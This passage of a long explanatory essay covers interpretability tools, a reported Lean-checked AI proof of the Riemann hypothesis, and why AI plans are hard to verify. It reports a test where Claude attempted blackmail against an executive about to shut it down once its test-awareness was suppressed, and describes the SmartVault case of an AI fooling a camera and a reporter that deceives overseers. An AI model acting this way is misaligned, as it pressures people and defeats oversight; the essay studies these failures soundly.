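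Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, illustrates this with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and "spider" is the kind of intermediate step the lens can pick up.

The J-space consists of the states that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states. Yet heavily suppressing it reduced the model's accuracy almost to zero on questions that needed several unwritten steps, while the model could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before.

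This is encouraging for overseers, because it suggests that a model's more deliberate unwritten reasoning depends on concepts it could put into words. But the lens can find only concepts that have a single-token name, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures only part of the model's real workspace. They also do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

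A concept without a human equivalent might produce no strong reading, or a list of apparently unrelated words. The researchers found some lists they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they had failed to recognise. Even a familiar concept can look odd. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions for a model in text that it reads) appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".

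The lens can also suggest the wrong concept. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, its readout included "submarine" and "ocean". Together, the words more likely stood for something like sea creatures, but a reader might think Claude was representing a submarine. With a concept that people lack, a reader would probably settle on the nearest familiar theme. Swapping directions is a useful way to check a label. When Claude had silently chosen soccer as its sport, the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Claude reported rugby. If a swap like this doesn't have the expected effect, the label is probably wrong or incomplete.

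### An invented example

Suppose a model plans repairs for an electricity network, and researchers find a pattern in its internal states that they call K. Each state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers search two separate halves of their data and find K as a direction in each. K passes the first test because the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 would mean they were identical. Unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, above or below zero.

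The researchers then give the model 1,000 new tasks, each involving one repair, and count how often it postpones the repair.

| Condition | Repairs postponed |
|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 300 |
| Random pattern suppressed | 295 |
| K suppressed | 180 |

Suppressing K leads to 115 fewer postponements than suppressing a random pattern. That is about six standard errors, so K passes the second test.

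Five attempts to label K give five different answers. The best is "ageing equipment", which fits 19 of the 20 passages that activate K most strongly. The researchers then test this label on 200 new passages, half of which activate K. It correctly predicts whether K activates on 116 of them (58%), while guessing would get about 50%. Checking only the top 20 passages would have made the label look much more accurate than it is.

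A natural language autoencoder does no better, but its overall score hides this. Say the internal states have 100 units of variation, of which K accounts for 2. The descriptions leave 25 units unexplained, which gives a score of 0.75. For K alone, they leave 1.8 of the 2 units unexplained:

1 − 1.8/2 = 0.1

If the descriptions had captured K perfectly, the overall score would have risen only to 0.768, so the researchers would have to calculate the score for K separately to see that the descriptions were missing it. The Jacobian lens gives "bridge", "owed" and "Tuesday" for K. K also passes the third test, at least until someone thinks of a better label.

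### What researchers can do without a name

The researchers can still flag plans in which K is unusually active and check them further. They can also track K during training. If K was active on one task in a thousand before a certain stage and forty in a thousand afterwards, they can look at what that stage rewarded. They can also compare models, which Hubinger's post calls model diffing. A pattern that appears in a new model but not in its predecessor is a sensible place to start investigating, although the older model may have represented the same information differently.

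Suppressing K is riskier. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which were signs that Claude had recognised the scenario as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Suppression revealed a tendency that the ordinary test had missed, but it did so by removing something that had been restraining Claude's behaviour. The researchers could interpret the result because they knew what the words meant, whereas with an unnamed pattern they would see only that the behaviour had become worse.

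None of these methods shows whether the model's use of K is benign. K might be active when a neighbouring power line could carry the load, so that the repair can safely wait, or when no inspector is due before the equipment fails. Both explanations could fit all the results so far. The researchers could tell them apart by changing the inspection dates while keeping the load the same, but only because someone has thought of both explanations. If K tracked something nobody has a concept for, they would not know what to change.

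Pierucci and colleagues argue that people can understand a representation partly through its relations, such as which inputs activate it and which other representations it resembles. That could help researchers predict when K will be active. If K were also close to the model's representation of deception, they would have good reason to be suspicious. But people also use the concept of deception to recognize when others are lying, and the model might be using K for that.

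*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that people who approve an AI system record what they do not understand and whether it matters. They could describe K precisely in that record by giving its coordinates and its effect on 1,000 tasks. To say whether it matters that they don't understand K, they would need some way to check the repair plans themselves.

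## Can a result be trusted when no one understands it?

Mathematicians can check some results without following the reasoning behind them, as they did in November 2026 with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many people considered this the most important open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. He published no paper with it, only 175,187 files of Lean code totalling about 17 million lines. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one file had comments. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. A day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct.

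The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth formula. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula's answer is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at a trillion is no more than about 1.1 million, and that it grows only slightly faster than a square root.

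### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a large and complicated program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, checks whether a proof is valid. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the rest, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tool produces.

The kernel's work is simple and extremely repetitive. In Lean, for example, the lemma that the square of an even number is even accepts only a proof that a number is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, it yields a proof that 36 is even. If someone supplies a proof that 6 is positive instead, the kernel rejects it. The kernel needs no information about why even squares matter or where the argument is going. Formal verification means using a computer to check, in this way, that every step of a proof or program follows the rules and that the whole meets its specification, the exact statement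 of what it is supposed to achieve.

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The questions are whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles without errors, whether the theorem it proves is the intended one, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

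Compiling the code took about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, and dozens of people did it successfully. Successful compilation alone would not have been enough to trust the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-writing tool report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had passed because of this bug.

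To find out what the code proved, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that this statement was the same as the one in Alpöge's theorem. This ruled out the trick of redefining "RiemannHypothesis" as something easy. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Lean lets authors assume things without proof, but it keeps a list of every assumption a theorem depends on. For this proof, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

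In 2026, AI systems found several flaws in the kernel that could have let a false proof through. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean's developers had fixed them, but *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which is hostile to the whole enterprise, adds that Lean had accepted some invalid AI-written proofs in the meantime. The best protection was to use several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, because a false proof would have to get past a flaw in every one. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Con-leche and one other checker have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that the axioms of set theory are sound.

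Lean code can also run programs while it compiles, and a malicious author could use them to interfere with the checking. So the checkers worked from a copy of the finished proof that could not run any code, a file of about 62 gigabytes.

### The lines people had to read

All these programs established that the proof proves the theorem as stated, but none could establish that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. People had to read it to find that out. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines in all, including the list of axioms. They cover the hypothesis itself and four related theorems. In ordinary notation, the main statement is:

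For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Small slips in such a statement can change it completely. Without the condition about negative even numbers, it would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. ζ is normally undefined at 1, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, he left this condition out, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, his statement would have been trivially false.

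Mistakes like these are less dangerous, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would eventually lead someone to the error. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse. If someone had accidentally added a condition that no number meets, the statement would be true only because it applied to nothing, and every checker would accept a one-line proof of it.

The main statement was well protected against this. Loeffler and Stoll had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody had adjusted it to suit the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it. Three of the other four statements extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to ζ and used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. These statements were new with the release and still had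 to be checked. In two of them, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would have made the statement false.

The twenty-odd lines also depend on other definitions, such as those of ζ and of a complex number. Sutherland's file containing the five statements and what they rely on in Mathlib has 51,692 entries. Nobody reread all of those in November. But people had built this part of Mathlib over years for many other purposes, and someone would probably have noticed a serious error in the definition of a complex number long before then.

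*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that mathematicians used to check statements almost without noticing. Anyone who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would usually spot a statement that made no sense. When a machine checks the proof, somebody has to check the statement separately, and programs can now produce certified theorems much faster than qualified people can check their statements.

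A dispute in November shows how a reader can misjudge a machine-checked proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines an objection by a critic, Nielsen, who worked down from the main theorem and found a condition that was meant to express a geometric property but was defined as "True". Nielsen concluded that the code proved only a tautology. But the condition does not appear in the statement of the theorem. A condition that always holds adds no information to a proof, so the later steps must have been justified by something else, or the checkers would have rejected them. Nielsen's discovery matters more for people who want to learn from the proof. The kernel does not check whether names match definitions, so a reader who trusted the condition's name would wrongly think the proof had established a geometric fact.

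### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Mathematicians started trying to understand the proof on the day it came out. Volunteers first looked for code they could delete. According to Jay, they found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that nobody had written out in Lean. Deleting everything the main theorem didn't use would have shortened the proof by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

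On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite that he and some colleagues had made with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two. A second edition of about 300,000 lines is easier to read and has much more documentation. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked the compact edition and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six kernels accepted it and the five theorems were unchanged.

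So nearly all the original length came from how Claude first wrote the argument. Aryal had already found that AI-written proofs tend to be less compact than human ones, and this is an extreme example. Jay estimates that the compact edition would come to fewer than 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of lines to pages. That is probably too low, since code written to be as short as possible packs more into each line, but a team of specialists could work through even several thousand pages.

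The outline of the argument is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate bounds a certain weighted sum over primes up to x. The bound is only slightly higher than √x, and it holds throughout certain long ranges of x, which occur however far out you go. The next step shows that a zero with a real part of, say, 0.6 would make the sum swing by amounts that grow like x^0.6. When x is 10^20, that is 10^12, a hundred times √x, so the sum would eventually exceed the bound. Therefore no zero can lie to the right of the line at ½. Finally, a known symmetry of ζ pairs each zero on one side of the line with one on the other, so there are none on the left either, apart from the negative even numbers.

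The estimate is the difficult part. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It proves the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, stated in classical terms. The guide does not prove any of the thirteen outright, but people can rely on the Lean proof while they work out readable arguments. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

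In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranks three results by how "digested" they are, meaning how far people have absorbed the proofs. The results, by Alpöge and others, appeared on the same day and were made with a great deal of help from AI. The most digested is a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down in a finite time. Next is a similar result for fluids with friction, where the strategy is clear but the paper still needs proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes last. All three came with versions in Lean that a computer can check, so how well people understood a result had little to do with how thoroughly it could be checked by computer.

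### Which barrier was it?

The Riemann proof was hard to understand because of its breadth as well as its length. Zador used a program to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. These figures are rough because the program relied mostly on the names of files and results, but number theorists have had the same impression. One of them, Filippo Nuccio, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Probably no one person knows all of that well, but specialists can divide it among themselves.

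The proof also contains new ideas, and people seem able to grasp at least some of them. Alpöge singled out one of Claude's suggestions as the kind that would astonish his colleagues. Claude proposed chaining together theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. The chain would use about √x lifts for primes up to x, or about a million when x is a trillion. Alpöge found this astounding, but he could see why √x was the natural length.

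Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it required no new kind of mathematics. The Lean proof is also somewhat reassuring because it must define every term it uses, ultimately from Mathlib's definitions, though unfolding them all could take more time than anyone has. But hardly anyone has read the hard estimate closely yet, and any idea that people would struggle to learn is most likely to be there.

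People understood another AI proof much faster. A classic problem called 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had long conjectured that no method could lower the exponent below 2. They had also conjectured that no method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map could lower the exponent below 3. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. (For a million numbers, the first reduction saves about 1% of the steps, so the result matters only for theory.) An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified it and strengthened the result. Someone else published *A simplified proof of polynomial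 improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) the same month.

Both hard problems had resisted human experts for a long time, but only one of the proofs was hard to understand. So how hard an argument is to find is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand.

### When the explanation and the proof differ

People who want to understand a verified result usually turn to a written account of it, and the account may not match what the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

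x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Anyone who assumed that the successful check applied to the written argument would have accepted a false proof.

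In a second example, the model translated a correct written proof into a different correct proof. Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI had published both a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds on a pressure term by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof settles whether the theorem is true but leaves the paper's own lemmas and arguments unchecked, though they don't say that the paper is wrong.

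They also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all the ambiguities of ordinary language is even harder than the halting problem, which Turing showed is unsolvable. That result concerns the worst cases, so a program might still do well on carefully written papers, and a reader could ask the authors what they meant.

Torres notes that Alpöge's release avoided the problem by having no written proof. The guides that other people are writing are still subject to it. The comments in Sernau's readable edition could also be wrong, because kernels do not check comments. A mathematician who learns the argument from these sources could pick up a false reason for a true theorem, much as a reader of a model's chain of thought can learn a reason the model never used. One remedy is to link each step of the explanation to the Lean theorem it describes,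 as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* does. Readers can then compare the two statements, which are short even when the proofs are long.

### Is an unread proof a proof?

Philosophers have argued about unreadable proofs since the four-colour theorem was proved. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read through one and see that it was right. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so he argued that mathematicians now accepted the theorem partly on experimental evidence.

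Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later Simon starts to say that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself. His colleagues trust him so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was much the same.

Today's AI systems resemble Simon more than Appel and Haken's computer did, because they come up with arguments as well as check them. Still, nobody accepted the Riemann proof because Claude said it was correct. Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks, but the checking programs determined whether the proof passed, and they would have rejected an invalid step from anyone. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier similarly used a proof assistant called Coq to check a proof of the four-colour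 theorem. That removed most of the doubt about the original programs, though the theorem still has no short proof.

De Toffoli and Duede renew Tymoczko's complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because people can in principle check the proof themselves. On their view, a proof must therefore be intelligible and shareable. They accept that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians constantly rely on colleagues' results from outside their own fields.

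The formal proof does well if the point of a proof is to avoid taking someone's word. Anyone with a large enough computer can download it and run the program con-leche in under four minutes. They have to trust the program, but they can also read it, and it is far shorter than the proof. A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

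The complaint is stronger if the point of a proof is to give people insight. Avigad (2026) says in *Mathematical Understanding* that philosophers have mostly asked how mathematical claims are justified, although people ultimately want understanding from mathematics. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that unintelligible proofs add little that others can build on, even if they are correct. His example is a 200,000-line computer-written formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing results. It offers no clear set of definitions and lemmas for others to use. By this standard, Alpöge's original release was a poor contribution and Sernau's readable edition may be a good one, though they prove the same theorems.

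The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem, stands between the two camps. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic, but says that rigorous human understanding is still required and expects it to be arduous to reach. The institute's principles concern both correctness and the "broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Under its rules, a solution must appear in a refereed publication and win general acceptance over at least two years, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

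Others see less reason to wait. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thinks that anyone who values mathematics for discovering what is true should welcome useful truths that people can't understand. It also quotes M. Levent Doğan, who asks why AI would get very good at proving theorems but stay unable to explain them. The essay replies that it doesn't assume AI will stay unable to explain them, and argues only that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before they accept a result.

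Waiting for mathematicians to digest the proof seems to add nothing to the case that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the proof, and De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about intelligibility gives no reason to doubt its conclusion. Some uses of the result require only that it be true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to be right only if the generalised hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof removes that condition, and programmers can use the test without knowing what a theta lift is. Anyone who wants to extend the proof's method to other functions does need to know, and will have to wait until the proof is digested or help digest it.

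### What took the place of understanding

The checks would have worked the same way if the proof had used concepts no human could ever learn. A kernel needs only exact definitions and rules, so a definition no mathematician understands is no harder for it to process than a familiar one of the same complexity. A theorem can therefore be verified despite all four barriers to understanding, even cognitive closure. This was possible here because several conditions held at once.

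Lean has exact rules for whether a step follows from earlier ones, which leave no room for judgement, so different checkers should always agree. The checkers could also examine every step rather than a sample. A single false step can ruin a proof, and a sample of a few thousand steps from 17 million lines would probably have missed it.

People could read the specification, and it used only concepts they already had. Claude's proof could introduce any concept, but the theorem had to answer the question Riemann had asked 167 years earlier about ζ, complex numbers and the number ½. If the conclusion had involved a concept that no human understood, the kernels could still have confirmed the proof, but people would not have understood what had been proved.

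The checkers were small and separate from the system that wrote the proof, but relying on them still requires some trust. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that a Lean proof guarantees the truth of its theorem only if Lean's logic is sound or, for some simple kinds of statement, at least free of contradictions. Gödel showed that a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency, so the formal proofs behind con-leche have to assume set theory instead. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and they relied on it just as much when they checked proofs by hand.

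Finally, the specification covered everything anyone needed from the result to rely on it. It did not require the proof to be short, well organised or readable. Claude's first proof was none of these, which was inconvenient for number theorists but did not affect whether the theorem was true.

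## Why is a plan harder to check than a proof?

Suppose an AI proposes to rid a region of malaria by releasing ten million genetically altered mosquitoes. One step of its plan might be that the mosquito population will collapse within two years of the release. Lean's kernel could not check this step the way it checked each step of the Riemann proof, because the collapse depends on the weather, predators and which mates the insects choose, and does not follow from the release by logic alone. A computer could check the arithmetic in a model of the region, but not whether the model is accurate.

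The Riemann proof also came with a complete list of its assumptions, Lean's three axioms. Nobody could write such a list for the mosquito plan. The plan might fail because villagers who noticed fewer mosquitoes stopped sleeping under nets, and the reviewers would have to think of that possibility themselves.

The goal is hard to state exactly, too. A plan could end malaria in the region by moving everyone out or by killing them. People can add conditions to rule these out, but they can't be sure they have thought of every bad way to succeed. Formal verification can still help with parts of a plan, such as the software that steers the drones carrying the insects. A false proof does no harm while people look for the error, but they may be unable to undo a bad plan once they have started it.

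### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

People sometimes accept a plan they can't follow because they trust the planner. Yudkowsky's idea of Vingean uncertainty, from an entry of that name on the website Arbital, helps show when this is reasonable. The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a person with artificially increased intelligence. The editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

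The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If its programmers could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So when they built a player stronger than themselves, they could not predict all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure what an agent will do but surer of the outcome.

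Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. You might give an obvious capture 40% and an odd-looking retreat 1%. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random using your percentages. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays the odd retreat, you assume it has found something you missed and think your chances are worse than before, but if RandomBlue plays it, you assume the move is bad and expect to win sooner.

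A surprising step in a machine's plan can be evidence that the plan will work. Kasparov had as much reason as Deep Blue's programmers to think its surprising moves were strong, but only the programmers had reason to be pleased. Vingean uncertainty, in which people can't predict a machine's moves but expect them to succeed, is reassuring when people know what the machine is aiming at and want the same thing. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because the rules define checkmate exactly and they wrote the code that searched for it. Developers don't write the aims of a trained AI this way. They can guess its aim from the results of its past actions, but a long record of results that people liked would fit both an AI that aims at good results and one that aims at approval. If it aims at approval, greater skill could make the outcome worse.

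### Options nobody would think of

Deep Blue's programmers also knew every kind of move it could make, because the rules of chess define the legal moves. The entry *real is rich* points out that a game in a real room offers many more options. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, or switch pieces while the opponent isn't looking. According to *rich domain*, a setting is rich if its best strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search through, and if our knowledge of how it works doesn't easily rule out possibilities. Nearly all real plans have to work in rich settings.

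In a rich setting, an agent may be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that its best options may lie outside the set that people can imagine. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player. But the draw is assured only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could use its circuits as a radio to get onto the internet, it could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people overall, if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

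Strong uncontainability is worse, because people would not recognise the option as good even if they saw it. An eleventh-century householder who wanted to cool her house might think of bringing in cold water from the river. A sketch of an air conditioner would not help her, because she doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. An overseer could likewise read a machine's whole plan and not recognise that it would work.

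The householder could learn some physics, but *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether there are useful strategies that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work. It also gives a reason not to expect surprises everywhere. We know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. We understand human psychology much less well, and people have repeatedly discovered surprising ways to exploit it. Overseers could therefore dismiss some plans on physical grounds, but many of the plans they care about depend on how people will react.

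### Instructions from ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that overseers who can't foresee a machine's options would find it difficult to limit them with instructions, even if the machine obeyed. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that don't fit human concepts well, so it might be unclear how an instruction applies to them. Nobody can give an example of an option that people could never think of, so Conitzer imagines that ants decide what humans do for them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans.

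In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start to die. In the second, they have more freedom, and they enjoy killing anteaters near a colony so much that they end up breeding them on enormous farms and releasing them beside the nests. Conitzer points out that the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain to them afterwards what had gone wrong. In the usual stories about misguided machines, such as the one that turns everything into paperclips, readers can spot the flaw at once.

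Tighter rules cause other problems. When the ants allow only actions they would recognise, the humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. If the ants instead make the Ant Hill sacred and allow everything else, the humans fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood human science. After some disagreement, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would no longer be much like ants.

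Conitzer's example of the anteater farms is weaker evidence about people than it seems. The ants can reward only something they recognise, the killing of an anteater. If they could have asked for as few ants as possible to be eaten, that instruction would have ruled out the farms even if no ant had thought of one. People can give instructions like that, such as "Do not kill anyone by any means", which covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

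But it may not cover results that have no agreed name. Suppose a machine destroys a dying patient's brain by scanning it, then runs an exact simulation. Philosophers disagree about whether the patient has survived, so the instruction not to kill doesn't settle whether the machine may do this. Conitzer's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the result itself is unfamiliar.

He also considers that AI may never be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, in which case people might still be able to follow its decisions with a lot of effort and help. He sees little reason to be confident of this. But he suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI are picturing these weaker systems, perhaps without realising it, and that their methods may suit such systems better.

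### Judging a plan by its outcome

People can tell that a room is cooler without understanding the air conditioner. Similarly, overseers might let a machine use methods they can't follow and judge only the results. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a good version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They argue that overseers may need answers only to ordinary questions, such as whether people are safe. In an online discussion of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra said that the way a diamond vanished from a vault could be beyond human comprehension, as long as people could understand that it was gone.

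They propose avoiding unfamiliar results. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and overseers should reject the plan. People would keep themselves safe, grow wiser, and leave the difficult cases to their future selves. Under this policy, Conitzer's humans could use the antifungal, because the ants could see that fewer of them were dying, but the humans could not send any ants into space. People would also lose some good futures, which seems reasonable if it lets them avoid the terrible ones.

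Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the policy. An AI could influence people gradually, so that their later judgments were mistaken even though nothing looked wrong at any point. They give the example of tiny machines in a man's brain. If he picks a random number and the machines make him say "seven", they accept an AI saying that he chose by chance, since the real cause may involve concepts that people lack. If the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, an AI's claim that he answered from memory would be plainly false. So the method should catch interference that replaces a cause people know about, but it could miss interference where they had no particular cause in mind.

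*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly separates what decision-makers understand themselves from what they have good grounds to take on trust. Someone who judged the malaria plan by its outcome would take the genetics on trust, but would need to know whether people had stopped catching malaria. If nobody could recall the mosquitoes after their release, she would have to decide beforehand, using a prediction. Even after the release, she would rely on blood tests and reports, which could be wrong.

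### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI controls its doors, locks and other machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the predicted video instead.

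A video of a diamond on its pedestal is a good sign only if the diamond is there. A sequence of actions could let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. A model that predicts this video correctly presumably has to represent the photograph somewhere internally. People would like to draw out this latent knowledge by asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They could understand both the question and the answer with concepts they already have.

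So they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions. They train it on cases that people can label with confidence. Training could produce what the report calls a direct translator, which finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person who watched the video would believe.

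Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 10,000 cases correctly and then test both reporters on 1,000 new plans. The diamond stays in the vault in 950 of them. In the other 50, someone steals it but the camera still shows it there.

| Cases | Direct translator correct | Human simulator correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 950 new plans, diamond safe | 950 | 950 |
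| 50 new plans, diamond stolen and camera fooled | 50 | 0 |

Both reporters matched the labels in all 10,000 training cases, so their scores gave no reason to prefer one over the other. If the people labelling the cases had been fooled once, the human simulator would have copied their mistake and still scored 10,000, while the translator would have scored 9,999, so training would have favoured the simulator.

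The human simulator is right about 95% of the new plans, but it can still lead to the wrong choice every time, because the AI doesn't choose a plan at random. Suppose the AI picks the plan with the best chance of a "yes" from the simulator. If the best honest plan has a 97% chance of ending with a diamond on camera, because thieves occasionally get through, and a plan with a photograph has a 99.9% chance, the AI picks the photograph.

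### Looking for an honest reporter

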